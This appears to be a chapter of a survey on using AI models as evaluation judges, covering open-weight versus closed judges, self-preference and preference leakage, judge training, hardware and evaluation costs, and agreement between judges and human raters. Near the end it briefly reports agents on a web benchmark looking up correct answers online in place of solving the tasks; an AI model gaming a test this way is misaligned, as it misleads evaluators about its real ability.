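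## Replacing a closed judge with an open-weight one

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight judge can read its token probabilities and activations, and can keep the same version for as long as they like. But they have to pay for hardware and may have to accept a weaker judge.

### Why some researchers refuse closed judges

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared 33 automatic ways of rating image captions with human ratings. Three of the 33 were general open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters used as judges. The researchers left out judges that rely on a closed model, for three reasons:

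- Vendors update and withdraw hosted models, so nobody can repeat a measurement later or extend it to a new test.
- The study's judges give a probability-weighted score over the digits 0 to 9, and closed services show only some of those probabilities.
- Nobody outside the company can check what a closed model was trained on.

They put repeatability first, but their results best support the third reason. Pearl, one of the scoring models they tested, was trained on a collection of human ratings called Spica. Spica's training data contained 68 per cent of the ratings in the test set of another collection, Polaris, nearly always with identical scores. When the researchers retrained Pearl without the duplicates, its Kendall's tau on Polaris fell from 0.613 to 0.576. It came twelfth on that test, but would have come first with the duplicates. The duplicates had raised tau by 0.064 on the ratings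 that were in Pearl's original training data, but by only 0.012 on images that were not in it.

The team could find this out because Pearl's training data and code are public. Downloading an open-weight judge solves the first two problems but usually not the third. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own judges may have seen the test photographs and reference captions, though probably not the human ratings.

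They seem to have lost little by avoiding closed judges. Another team had reported a tau of 0.582 on Polaris for a GPT-4o judge that worked without reference captions, which is close to the range for the open-weight judges that did the same. The two teams used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, add two practical objections. Fees grow quickly in large experiments, and an evaluator who uses a hosted judge has to send the material to someone else's server, which may be unacceptable for medical, legal or school records. (The second objection applies just as much to an open-weight judge on a rented service.)

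### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers and those of related models, matters most when a company's model judges that company's products against a rival's.

In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) had four models do banking tasks and four judges mark the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ranked itself first, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also ranked Sonnet 4.6 first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only judge whose developer had no model in the test, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. This looks like self-preference, but no person marked the work, so GPT-5.5 may have been correct to rank itself first.

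*Who Judges Matters* (2026) covers earlier research on the problem that a plain difference in scores mixes bias with real differences in quality. Human ratings of both products can separate the two. Suppose a vendor's judge gives the vendor's chatbot an average of 8.0 and a rival's 7.0, while people give them 7.5 and 7.0. The judge's gap is 1.0 and the human gap is 0.5, which leaves half a point that quality, as people rate it, doesn't explain. Severity can't explain it either, because an offset that applies to both products cancels out of the gap.

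Mukherjee, Sitaram and two colleagues at Microsoft ran a more careful version of this test in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Three models had written health advice in Indian languages, and two of them belonged to the same model families as some of the judges. For each question, the researchers compared a judge's rating of the answer from its own family's model with the ratings that people and the other judges gave the same answer. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Pombal and colleagues did find family bias in other tests, so an evaluator can't assume it is present or absent.

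Part of the bias may come from labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told whose work they were rating and the researchers allowed for quality and severity. The same items averaged 5.16 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.60 when labelled as another model's, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. However, the blind experiment deliberately removed each model's writing style, so it doesn't show whether a judge favours prose that resembles its own. Evaluators should still hide the models' names, since this is easy to do.

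Developers often train a new model on text that an existing model wrote. If the existing model, or a relative of it, later judges the new one, it may favour habits that the new model learned from it. This bias is called preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training text: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. In its experiments, judges favoured the related "student" models, and this bias was harder to detect than previously known biases.

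An outsider who has human ratings of both products can measure the judge's total bias on the questions tested. Without those ratings, high marks from a company's judge for its own product could reflect quality, self-preference or leakage. Even with them, the outsider doesn't know which models are related, because vendors seldom publish enough about their training data. A rival may have trained on the judge's output too, in which case the judge would favour both products over a third company's. An open-weight judge from a developer with no product in the test removes the obvious conflict of interest, but some of the models under test may still have been trained on output from models in the judge's family.

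### How to train a judge

An evaluator with an open-weight model can fine-tune it to judge. The training data are examples, each with a question, one or more answers, and the verdict the judge should give. The model tries to predict each verdict one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right tokens more probable. If $x$ is the question with its answers and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the verdict, the program lowers

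$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w\bigl(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\bigr)$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that the model gives a token with its current weights $w$. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Human verdicts are expensive, so early projects copied a closed judge instead. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers from 11 models and had GPT-4 score them in pairs and explain its scores. The 100,000 training examples cost about $4,000. They then used these examples to train Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, in versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The training mattered a great deal, because the 13-billion version had previously failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77 per cent of the questions.

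They also changed the training data to reduce particular faults. To weaken position bias, they added copies of the examples with the two answers swapped. In an experiment with 3,500 examples, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 73 to 79 per cent with these copies. They included reference answers in some examples but not others, because a judge trained in only one of these formats did worse in the other.

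Model size helped more than extra data. The largest model agreed with GPT-4 on 85 per cent of pairs after training on 3,500 examples, while the smallest reached 84 per cent after training on all 100,000.

Zhu and colleagues report that in a test with human labels, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4. This is better evidence than their claim that JudgeLM's agreement exceeds 90 per cent and surpasses agreement between humans. The 90 per cent is agreement with GPT-4, and the human figure of 82 per cent comes from a different set of questions, MT-bench.

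Prometheus, another early trained judge, also learned from synthetic feedback. Han and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.897 with human raters when given a rubric written for the task. For Prometheus 2, released in 2024, the developers trained one copy of a model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights into a judge that could do both.

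Copying a closed judge also copies its preferences, and may break the vendor's rules. OpenAI's 2023 business terms forbade customers to train competing models on its models' output, except for models that mainly classify data and that the customer didn't distribute. A private pass-or-fail judge might have qualified for this exception, but a downloadable one like JudgeLM would not have. Anthropic's commercial terms also banned training competing models. Vendors revise such terms, so an evaluator needs to read the current version before paying for training data.

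### Trained judges against general models

Newer general models follow a judging prompt without special training, so the benefit of fine-tuning is now smaller and less certain. In the captioning study, a fine-tuned judge called Rigel came first on the three older benchmarks. On the three recent ones, the general models led the official ranking. Rigel scored slightly higher, but Zhang and colleagues didn't rank it there because its training data overlapped with those tests. They found no sign that the overlap explained its lead, though their check could have missed an advantage of a few points.

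The Microsoft researchers trained three open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on human ratings of health advice, and tested them on questions that were not in the training data. All the correlations with people were low:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Three open-weight models, untrained | 0.081 |
| The same, with human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.122 |
| The same, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.129 |
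| One of them, fine-tuned and given examples in the prompt | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 0.123 |

Putting human-rated examples in the prompt achieved most of what fine-tuning did, and it also works with a closed judge. The 0.184 result is encouraging for a 24-billion-parameter model, but the researchers tried that combination on only one family, and for each method they reported the best version they trained.

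Fine-tuning mainly spread the judges' scores over more of the scale. Their scores varied about a third as much as the human scores before training, and about as much afterwards. At most 3.5 per cent of the change moved the scores towards the human pattern, so an evaluator who looked only at the spread would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked very well.

### Memory, rental prices and compression

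To run a judge, the evaluator needs enough graphics memory for all its weights, which is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each:

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 685 billion | 1 | 685 GB | 9 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |

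These are minimums, because the judge also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of answers it judges at once. Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. That makes it faster but doesn't much reduce the memory it needs, because different tokens use different parameters.

*What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an undated draft with prices from around the start of 2026, gives some idea of what it costs to run an open-weight model. A small L4 card, which can run most compressed models of up to 32 billion parameters, rented for about $0.80 an hour. A machine with eight A100 cards cost $20 an hour, one with eight H100s $36, and one with eight of the larger B200s $74. Running Kimi K2 at one byte per parameter cost about $40 an hour, or $29,000 for a month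 of continuous use. The draft's example of running DeepSeek V3.2 on eight H100s doesn't work, because the model's 685 billion parameters need 685 GB at one byte each and the cards together hold only 640 GB.

Renting a machine to run a very large judge makes financial sense only if the evaluator uses it heavily. The draft lists a hosted version of Kimi K2 at $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, a judging call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 costs about a fifth of a cent, so a machine rented at $40 an hour becomes cheaper only above about 20,000 calls an hour. Below that volume, an evaluator who rents is paying extra for control over the model version and access to its internals.

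Small judges are much cheaper to run. JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version compared 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs when it gave scores without reasons. At the GPU price used in this draft, that is about $1 of computing. When it also wrote out its reasons, the run took 50 minutes.

Evaluators can fit a larger judge on the same hardware by compressing it, through either quantisation or pruning (setting some weights to zero). In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of compressing models on ten financial tasks. Quantisation to four or eight bits usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Pruning half the weights cut accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 points, and the worst-affected model kept writing until it reached its length limit on about 45 per cent of the questions, mostly repeating itself or losing track of the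 question.

They also checked whether perplexity, a quick measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, would have revealed the damage. It ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but not for numerical questions. A compressed judge that still writes fluent reasons may therefore have lost the ability to check a calculation.

The compressed models in these experiments answered questions rather than judging answers, so the evidence on judging is indirect. Quantisation could make a judge's marks harsher without impairing its reasoning. An evaluator can treat the compressed judge as a new version and have both versions score the same anchors before switching.

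### Whether smaller judges are good enough

Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, 43 of them open-weight models and 11 closed. Each judge compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and rated each one right, partly right or wrong. Three human experts did the same. Twenty-two of the open-weight judges and five of the closed ones passed both the correlation test and the kappa test.

| Judge | Parameters | Kappa with the experts | Passed |
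|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 0.812 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.785 | Yes |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 0.774 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not published | 0.768 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.749 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.730 | No |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.728 | No |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Not published | 0.720 | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 0.686 | No |
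| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.532 | No |

The experts' kappa with one another was 0.801. No judge with fewer than 12 billion parameters passed, but size alone is a poor guide. Of the two 12-billion-parameter models in the table, one passed and the other did worse than a model a third its size. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the experts slightly better than they agreed with one another, and its weights fit on one 80 GB GPU.

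This was a fairly easy judging task because the judge was given the right answer. The results suggest that an evaluator with reference answers can use a judge of about 30 billion parameters. They are little evidence of how well such a judge can assess whether advice is helpful or a story is good.

ExpertLongBench appears to offer evidence that open-weight judges can replace closed ones on harder tasks. Its 11 tasks include summarising court cases and writing clinical notes, and the judge uses a checklist to compare a model's output with an expert's, item by item. Ruan and colleagues tested open-weight judges as replacements for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. Among smaller judges, Mistral Nemo reached 0.80, Qwen2.5-7B 0.78 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.65, while a majority vote of these three reached 0.82. Agreement was lowest on two legal tasks with very long documents,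 for which the researchers recommend larger judges.

But they treated GPT-4o's scores as the truth, so these figures measure only how closely other judges match it. To justify using GPT-4o, they compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks and found kappas of 0.81 to 0.89, but this too is agreement between two AI models. People checked whether GPT-4o had extracted the checklist items properly, which is different from scoring them. In the test against human experts, GPT-4o failed, Qwen2.5-72B passed, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as GPT-4o. So where an open-weight judge disagrees with GPT-4o on ExpertLongBench, GPT-4o could be wrong.

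### When judges agree with each other but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tests whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. It covers 170,890 calls to 42 judges, of which 15 were general models and 27 were trained or otherwise adapted versions. The main comparison uses 1,182 answers from Pariksha, a test of everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer independently.

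There were three criteria. "Task quality" asks whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. The researchers class the other two, the quality of the language and whether the answer makes things up, as subjective. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Many judges and many people |
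|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |

On the subjective criteria, two judges agree with each other about as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree only 58 to 66 per cent as much as two people. The agreement between judges in the first column therefore doesn't show that they can replace the human panel.

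Individual ratings are noisy, and noise lowers all three correlations. A standard formula removes its effect. Let $r_{JJ}$, $r_{HH}$ and $r_{JH}$ be the correlations between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person. If everyone's individual errors are independent, the average of very many judges and the average of very many people have a correlation of

$$\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}}$$

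For language, that is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58, the last figure in the table. It would be 1 if the judges and the people were rating the same thing, so the judges' shared idea of good language differs noticeably from the one people share.

The researchers' examples suggest that, on health questions, the judges rewarded medically complete answers, while people gave more weight to whether someone could afford the treatment or reach a clinic, and to whether the answer was reassuring.

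An evaluator must compare each judge with one person at a time, because an average of three people is less noisy and therefore easier to agree with. On task quality, switching to the average raises the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the correlation of 0.474 between two people. An evaluator who compared those last two figures could wrongly report that the judges had outperformed the human raters.

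The same shared preferences limit what a panel of judges can do. The researchers held back one person at a time, then compared that person and panels of judges with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, where a correlation of $r$ is an angle of $\arccos r$. Converted back to correlations, they are:

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
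|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

On task quality, two judges are enough to beat one person. For the two subjective criteria, the researchers conclude that no panel of any size would match one person, which goes too far. They assumed that each extra judge brings a fixed fraction of the previous judge's improvement, but the benefit of averaging fades more slowly than that. If one judge has a correlation of $r_1$ with the human average, a panel of $k$ similar judges should reach

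$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}}$$

For made-up content, this predicts 0.42 with five judges, close to the measured 0.41. With more judges, the prediction rises towards 0.49, passing the figure for a single person at about eight to ten judges. For language, a very large panel would roughly match one person.

However, a large panel of people would do far better, at about 0.73 for made-up content by the same formula. The main conclusion, that a panel can't make up for what all its members miss, still holds because adding judges removes their individual noise but not the preferences they share.

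Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Among the general models that judged the health advice, the most similar pair was OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their similarity was 0.72, while the average was 0.16. The three most similar pairs all paired models from different companies.

The health results look worse than Pariksha's, with an average correlation of only 0.093 between a judge and the human scores. They are also harder to interpret. The health dataset merges scores from 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can measure how well the annotators agreed with one another, and noisy human labels may explain much of the low correlation. The Pariksha findings are limited too, because only one criterion was verifiable and the gap between the judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people ranged from 0.227 in Bengali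 to almost nothing in Telugu.

An evaluator can run the same check before relying on a panel of judges if each item in a sample has at least three independent human ratings. The evaluator compares the judges and one held-out human rater with the remaining raters, and reports all three correlations together. If the judges fall short, the researchers recommend giving them human-rated examples instead of adding more judges.

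### What changes when the judge does

If a judge's bias affects all models about equally, it distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts their absolute scores. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek's V4 Pro to mark the numerical answers from their compressed models, then had Claude Sonnet 5 mark them all again. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between compression methods remained significant and kept its direction.

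They also checked which judge agreed more closely with a person. The two judges had agreed on 91.6 per cent of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers marked all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing either judge's verdict. When the results were weighted by how common agreements and disagreements were, DeepSeek matched the researcher's marks 91.4 per cent of the time and Claude 90.0 per cent. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the researcher accepted, and Claude did the opposite. The judges were about equally accurate, but an evaluator who switched from one to the other halfway through would have recorded a false improvement of up to 15 points.

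In Ahuja's banking test, all four judges ranked the open-weight Llama 3.3 last, with an average of 3.15 out of 5. The other three models averaged 4.09, 4.30 and 4.31. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gave marks between 0.3 and 1.1 points lower than Sonnet's, a larger difference than the 0.22 points separating those three models. A bank could rule out Llama for these tasks using any of the four judges, but its choice among the other three would depend on which judge it used.

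## What an evaluation costs and who can pay for it

An evaluator who uses an AI judge pays for the answers of the models under test, the judge's verdicts, human labels and repeats. If $M$ models answer $N$ questions in each of $R$ runs, and people label $L$ of the answers, the bill is

$$C = M N R\,(a + j) + L\,h$$

where $a$ is the price of one answer, $j$ the price of one verdict and $h$ the price of one human label. When the answers are short texts, the labels tend to be the largest item. When the models under test are agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, running them can cost far more than everything else.

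### A budget for a small research group

Suppose a group compares five leading models on 2,200 questions and runs each model three times. Experts label 200 of each model's answers from the first run.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at the same price as Astra, so we assume that all five models cost this much. If a model reads a 500-token question and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and reply, its answer costs 8.4 cents. Sol is the judge, and each verdict costs 0.9 cents if it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500.

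Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) assumed in *PaperBench* that an expert costs $100 an hour. At that rate, a label that takes five minutes costs $8.33.

| Item | Calculation | First evaluation | After a judge update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, first run | 11,000 at 8.4 cents | $924 | $0 |
| Verdicts, first run | 11,000 at 0.9 cents | $99 | $99 |
| Answers, two repeats | 22,000 at 8.4 cents | $1,848 | $0 |
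| Verdicts, two repeats | 22,000 at 0.9 cents | $198 | $198 |
| Human labels | 1,000 at $8.33 | $8,333 | $0 |
| Total | | $11,402 | $297 |

Human labels make up almost three quarters of the total cost. Repeat runs need no new labels, because the first run's labels already show how the judge treats each model's answers. After a judge update, the group pays only for new verdicts, which cost about $300. A 200-call check of the new version costs about $2. Adding a sixth model costs about $2,280, including $1,667 for labels.

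Choosing a different judge changes the total fairly little. Using Astra would raise the price of all the verdicts from $297 to $1,188, and using GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sold for $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, would lower it to $15. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a half-price rate for batches of requests that can wait, and OpenAI has a similar discount. Using batch discounts throughout would save about $1,500. But having three experts label each answer, which the group needs to do to check whether people agree, would add almost $17,000. The budget also leaves out the researchers' own pay, and the hardware if they run an open-weight judge themselves.

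### What the judge costs in PaperBench

The judge accounts for a much larger share of the cost when it has to read a lot. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. The judge then checks the work against 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. It is given the paper and the relevant files for each criterion separately, so it reads about 50 million tokens per paper and writes 2 million.

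Starace and colleagues compared five judges with human marks on attempts at five papers. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A perfect score is 1, and random marking scored 0.49. Prices are from March 2025.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $160 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $1,320 |
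| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $1,440 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $2,400 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $16,600 |

The o1 judge cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini for a gain of 0.01, which is too small to mean much with five papers. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and was clearly worse. Running o1 as the agent cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all twenty, and using o1 to judge the results would have cost twice as much as that. Similarly, in Grynets and colleagues' work on database code, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversion being judged.

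Starace and colleagues estimate that human marking would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work. They also write that marking by hand took tens of hours, so the real cost is probably higher.

At November 2026 prices, the same number of tokens would cost $480 per paper with Astra or Fable 5.2, $120 with Sol and $6 with Luna. Twenty papers would cost $9,600, $2,400 or $120. Caching can lower the cost further, because the judge rereads the paper for every criterion and vendors charge much less for text their servers have recently processed. If 90% of the input came from the cache, Astra would cost about $150 per paper. An evaluator could use the human-marked attempts that Starace and colleagues collected to test whether Luna marks well enough.

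### Agents and the price of repeats

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, or $1.84 each on average. The average cost of evaluating one agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that evaluation to cost $20,000, half as much as all the other runs combined.

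Much of the difference in cost comes from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5 with a different scaffold cost $171 and solved 42 per cent.

For $40,000 they could run most combinations only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of costs from April, estimates that eight runs of each would cost roughly $320,000. The reason for repeating is that an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, its average score over $N$ tasks and $R$ runs has a standard error of

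$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{R}}$$

With 50 tasks and an even chance of success on each, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for one run and 2.5 for eight. This is the worst case, since an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others varies less. Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. The survey cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance dropped from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when an agent had to succeed on all eight.

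Some tests may need fewer than eight runs. A small team tested models on a set of maths problems and found that averaging two runs removed most of the instability in the ranking, while a third run mainly narrowed the error bars.

By April 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, so it doesn't show what its tests would cost with current models. The closest comparison is the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, one full run cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for the older Opus 4.8.

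In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost an average of $3.76 per task at the highest of its five reasoning settings, 20 per cent more than Fable 5. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's output rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million and its score from 58 to 66. At $50 per million tokens, the output alone cost about $655 at the lowest setting and $7,185 at the highest. An evaluator who saves money by using a low setting will therefore underestimate what the model can do. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper per token, but the cost of a run also depends on how many tokens it uses.

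### Testing on fewer questions

An evaluator can often drop most of a test's questions without much changing how the models rank. HELM, a large collection of language tests from 2022, has about 65,000 questions in its core set, and running it could cost more than $10,000 per model. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking. Even with 400 times fewer questions, the models stayed in the same small groups.

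If a model answers half the questions correctly and the questions are a simple random sample, its score has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points with 65,000 questions and 2 points with 650. The larger error is still small enough to distinguish two models that are ten points apart.

Perlitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure that reduced computing by a factor of up to 200. It tests a new model on a small sample and stops if the model ranks low, where its exact place hardly matters. Otherwise it moves to a larger sample. A model that ranks near the top may need the full test, so the largest reductions don't apply to the models that most evaluators care about. Even the full HELM could not reliably separate the top two models. Perlitz and colleagues also advise against dropping whole subjects, which changed the rankings much more than dropping questions within each subject.

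Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut, often between 50 and 300, so a hundredfold cut would leave three at most. Each remaining task still needs a long run, and the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. If a share $p$ of agents solves a task, the information that task gives about their relative ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of them solve it and about 0.05 when 95 per cent do.

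The rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks on seven benchmarks, making the test about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper (the April survey rounds this to 2 to 3.5). For a typical agent, it saves $189 of $276 on Online Mind2Web but only $10 of $22 on a test of airline customer service. The rule needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to fifteen for stable results, so an evaluator with no earlier data saves nothing at first. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead shortens each run by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed.

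What these cuts lose is the score. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 30 hard ones, and the evaluator keeps only the medium ones:

| Agent | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Full score | Score on medium tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54% | 60% |
| B | 30 | 16 | 0 | 46% | 40% |
| C | 30 | 24 | 15 | 69% | 60% |

A still beats B, but the gap grows from 8 points to 20. C, the only agent that can solve the hard tasks, now ties with A. An evaluator looking for a dangerous new ability would miss it, because the tasks that reveal it are the ones earlier agents failed.

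An evaluator can try to predict the full score from the remaining tasks. With Ndzomga's rule, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.91, but the predicted scores explained only 67 per cent of the variation in the real ones. On Online Mind2Web, when the agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier data, predictions could be worse than giving every agent the average score, even though the ranking was still reliable. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability and recommends running the full benchmark after any large jump in performance.

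Skipping a stage of a test can lose more information than dropping some of its tasks. A cheaper version of PaperBench checks the agent's code without running it. This halves the cost of the agent's work and reduces the cost of marking with o3-mini to $10 per paper, but o1's results on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

### Whether only developers can afford it

According to the April survey, reliable evaluation is becoming affordable only to the developers of leading models. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new models might cost millions of dollars a year. A government institute could afford that, but a university group usually could not.

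The evidence for cheaper work comes mostly from tests with short answers. Sunkavalli's audit of twelve essay judges cost about $460. The team that tested models on 105 university-level maths problems in Spanish spent about $2,040, of which $1,750 was prize money for the people who wrote the problems. But each problem has a single correct answer, so the team needed neither a judge nor human ratings. The $2,040 also excludes salaries. The team estimates that three full-time people could repeat the work in three to four months, which would add roughly $29,000 to $38,000 at $20 an hour.

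Small groups can therefore afford useful evaluations, especially in languages and subjects that developers neglect, but they need outside money to test the newest agents repeatedly on long tasks. That money doesn't have to come from a developer. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes.

Falling prices reduce only some of the costs of evaluation. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, results that cost $40,000 would cost about $3,000 after a year. But an evaluator usually has to test the newest model, and running the Intelligence Index cost twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. Cottier points out that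 waiting until the tests are cheap defeats much of their purpose, because by then many people can afford to use the same abilities.

Falling prices can save more money on the judge, which only has to be good enough for the task. When answers are hard to check, though, the judge has to improve as the models under test do. Human labels don't get cheaper as model prices fall. If all the model prices in the small group's budget fell thirteenfold, the labels would make up 97 per cent of the total.

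### Shared results, credits and public computers

Evaluators often pay for runs that someone else has already done. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their runs, containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Ndzomga could study shorter benchmarks without running any agents because Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard and one other publish the result of every task. He asks other benchmark developers to do the same, in a single file with one row for each agent and task. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for such results and an archive on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with contributions from dozens of people and groups.

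The April survey claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. Its own figures don't support this for agents, since using a result twice halves the cost and shorter benchmarks already cut it by at least half. But archives of saved answers could save a great deal in testing judges. A group testing a new judge on these answers pays only for the verdicts, and if the archive includes human labels, the group also avoids paying for labeling, the largest item in the budget.

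Publishing everything can also let agents look up answers online instead of working them out. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one web benchmark in which an agent had located the correct answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Archives can reduce this risk by keeping some test items private, but then other groups cannot check those results.

Vendors sometimes subsidise evaluations with credits, which are free use of their models. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to evaluate its own models, and Anthropic says that discounts for academic research may be available. There is no sign that the credits influenced the leaderboard, which reported unflattering results about OpenAI's models along with everyone else's. But a group that depends on them can test only the models whose makers are generous, and it may be reluctant to publish something that could end the arrangement.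 If the credits stop, it can't repeat its own work. Credits also don't pay for human labels. An evaluator can limit the dependence by disclosing the credits and keeping enough independent money for at least one full repeat. (Money doesn't solve every problem: Starace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of Anthropic's rate limits.)

Public computing centres give researchers free time on their machines, which can run open-weight models but not closed ones. In PaperBench, each agent uses a graphics card for 12 hours per paper, which costs about $18 at the survey's prices. Free computing would save about $360 on the twenty papers, but the evaluator would still owe the vendor about $8,000 for running o1 and $1,320 for the o3-mini judge.

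## The access that outside evaluators get, and whether it is enough

Even a perfectly calibrated judge scores only the answers it is given. Whether those answers show what the tested model can do depends on the evaluator's access to that model. Researchers, auditors and developers disagree about how much access an outside evaluation needs.

### The dispute over black-box audits

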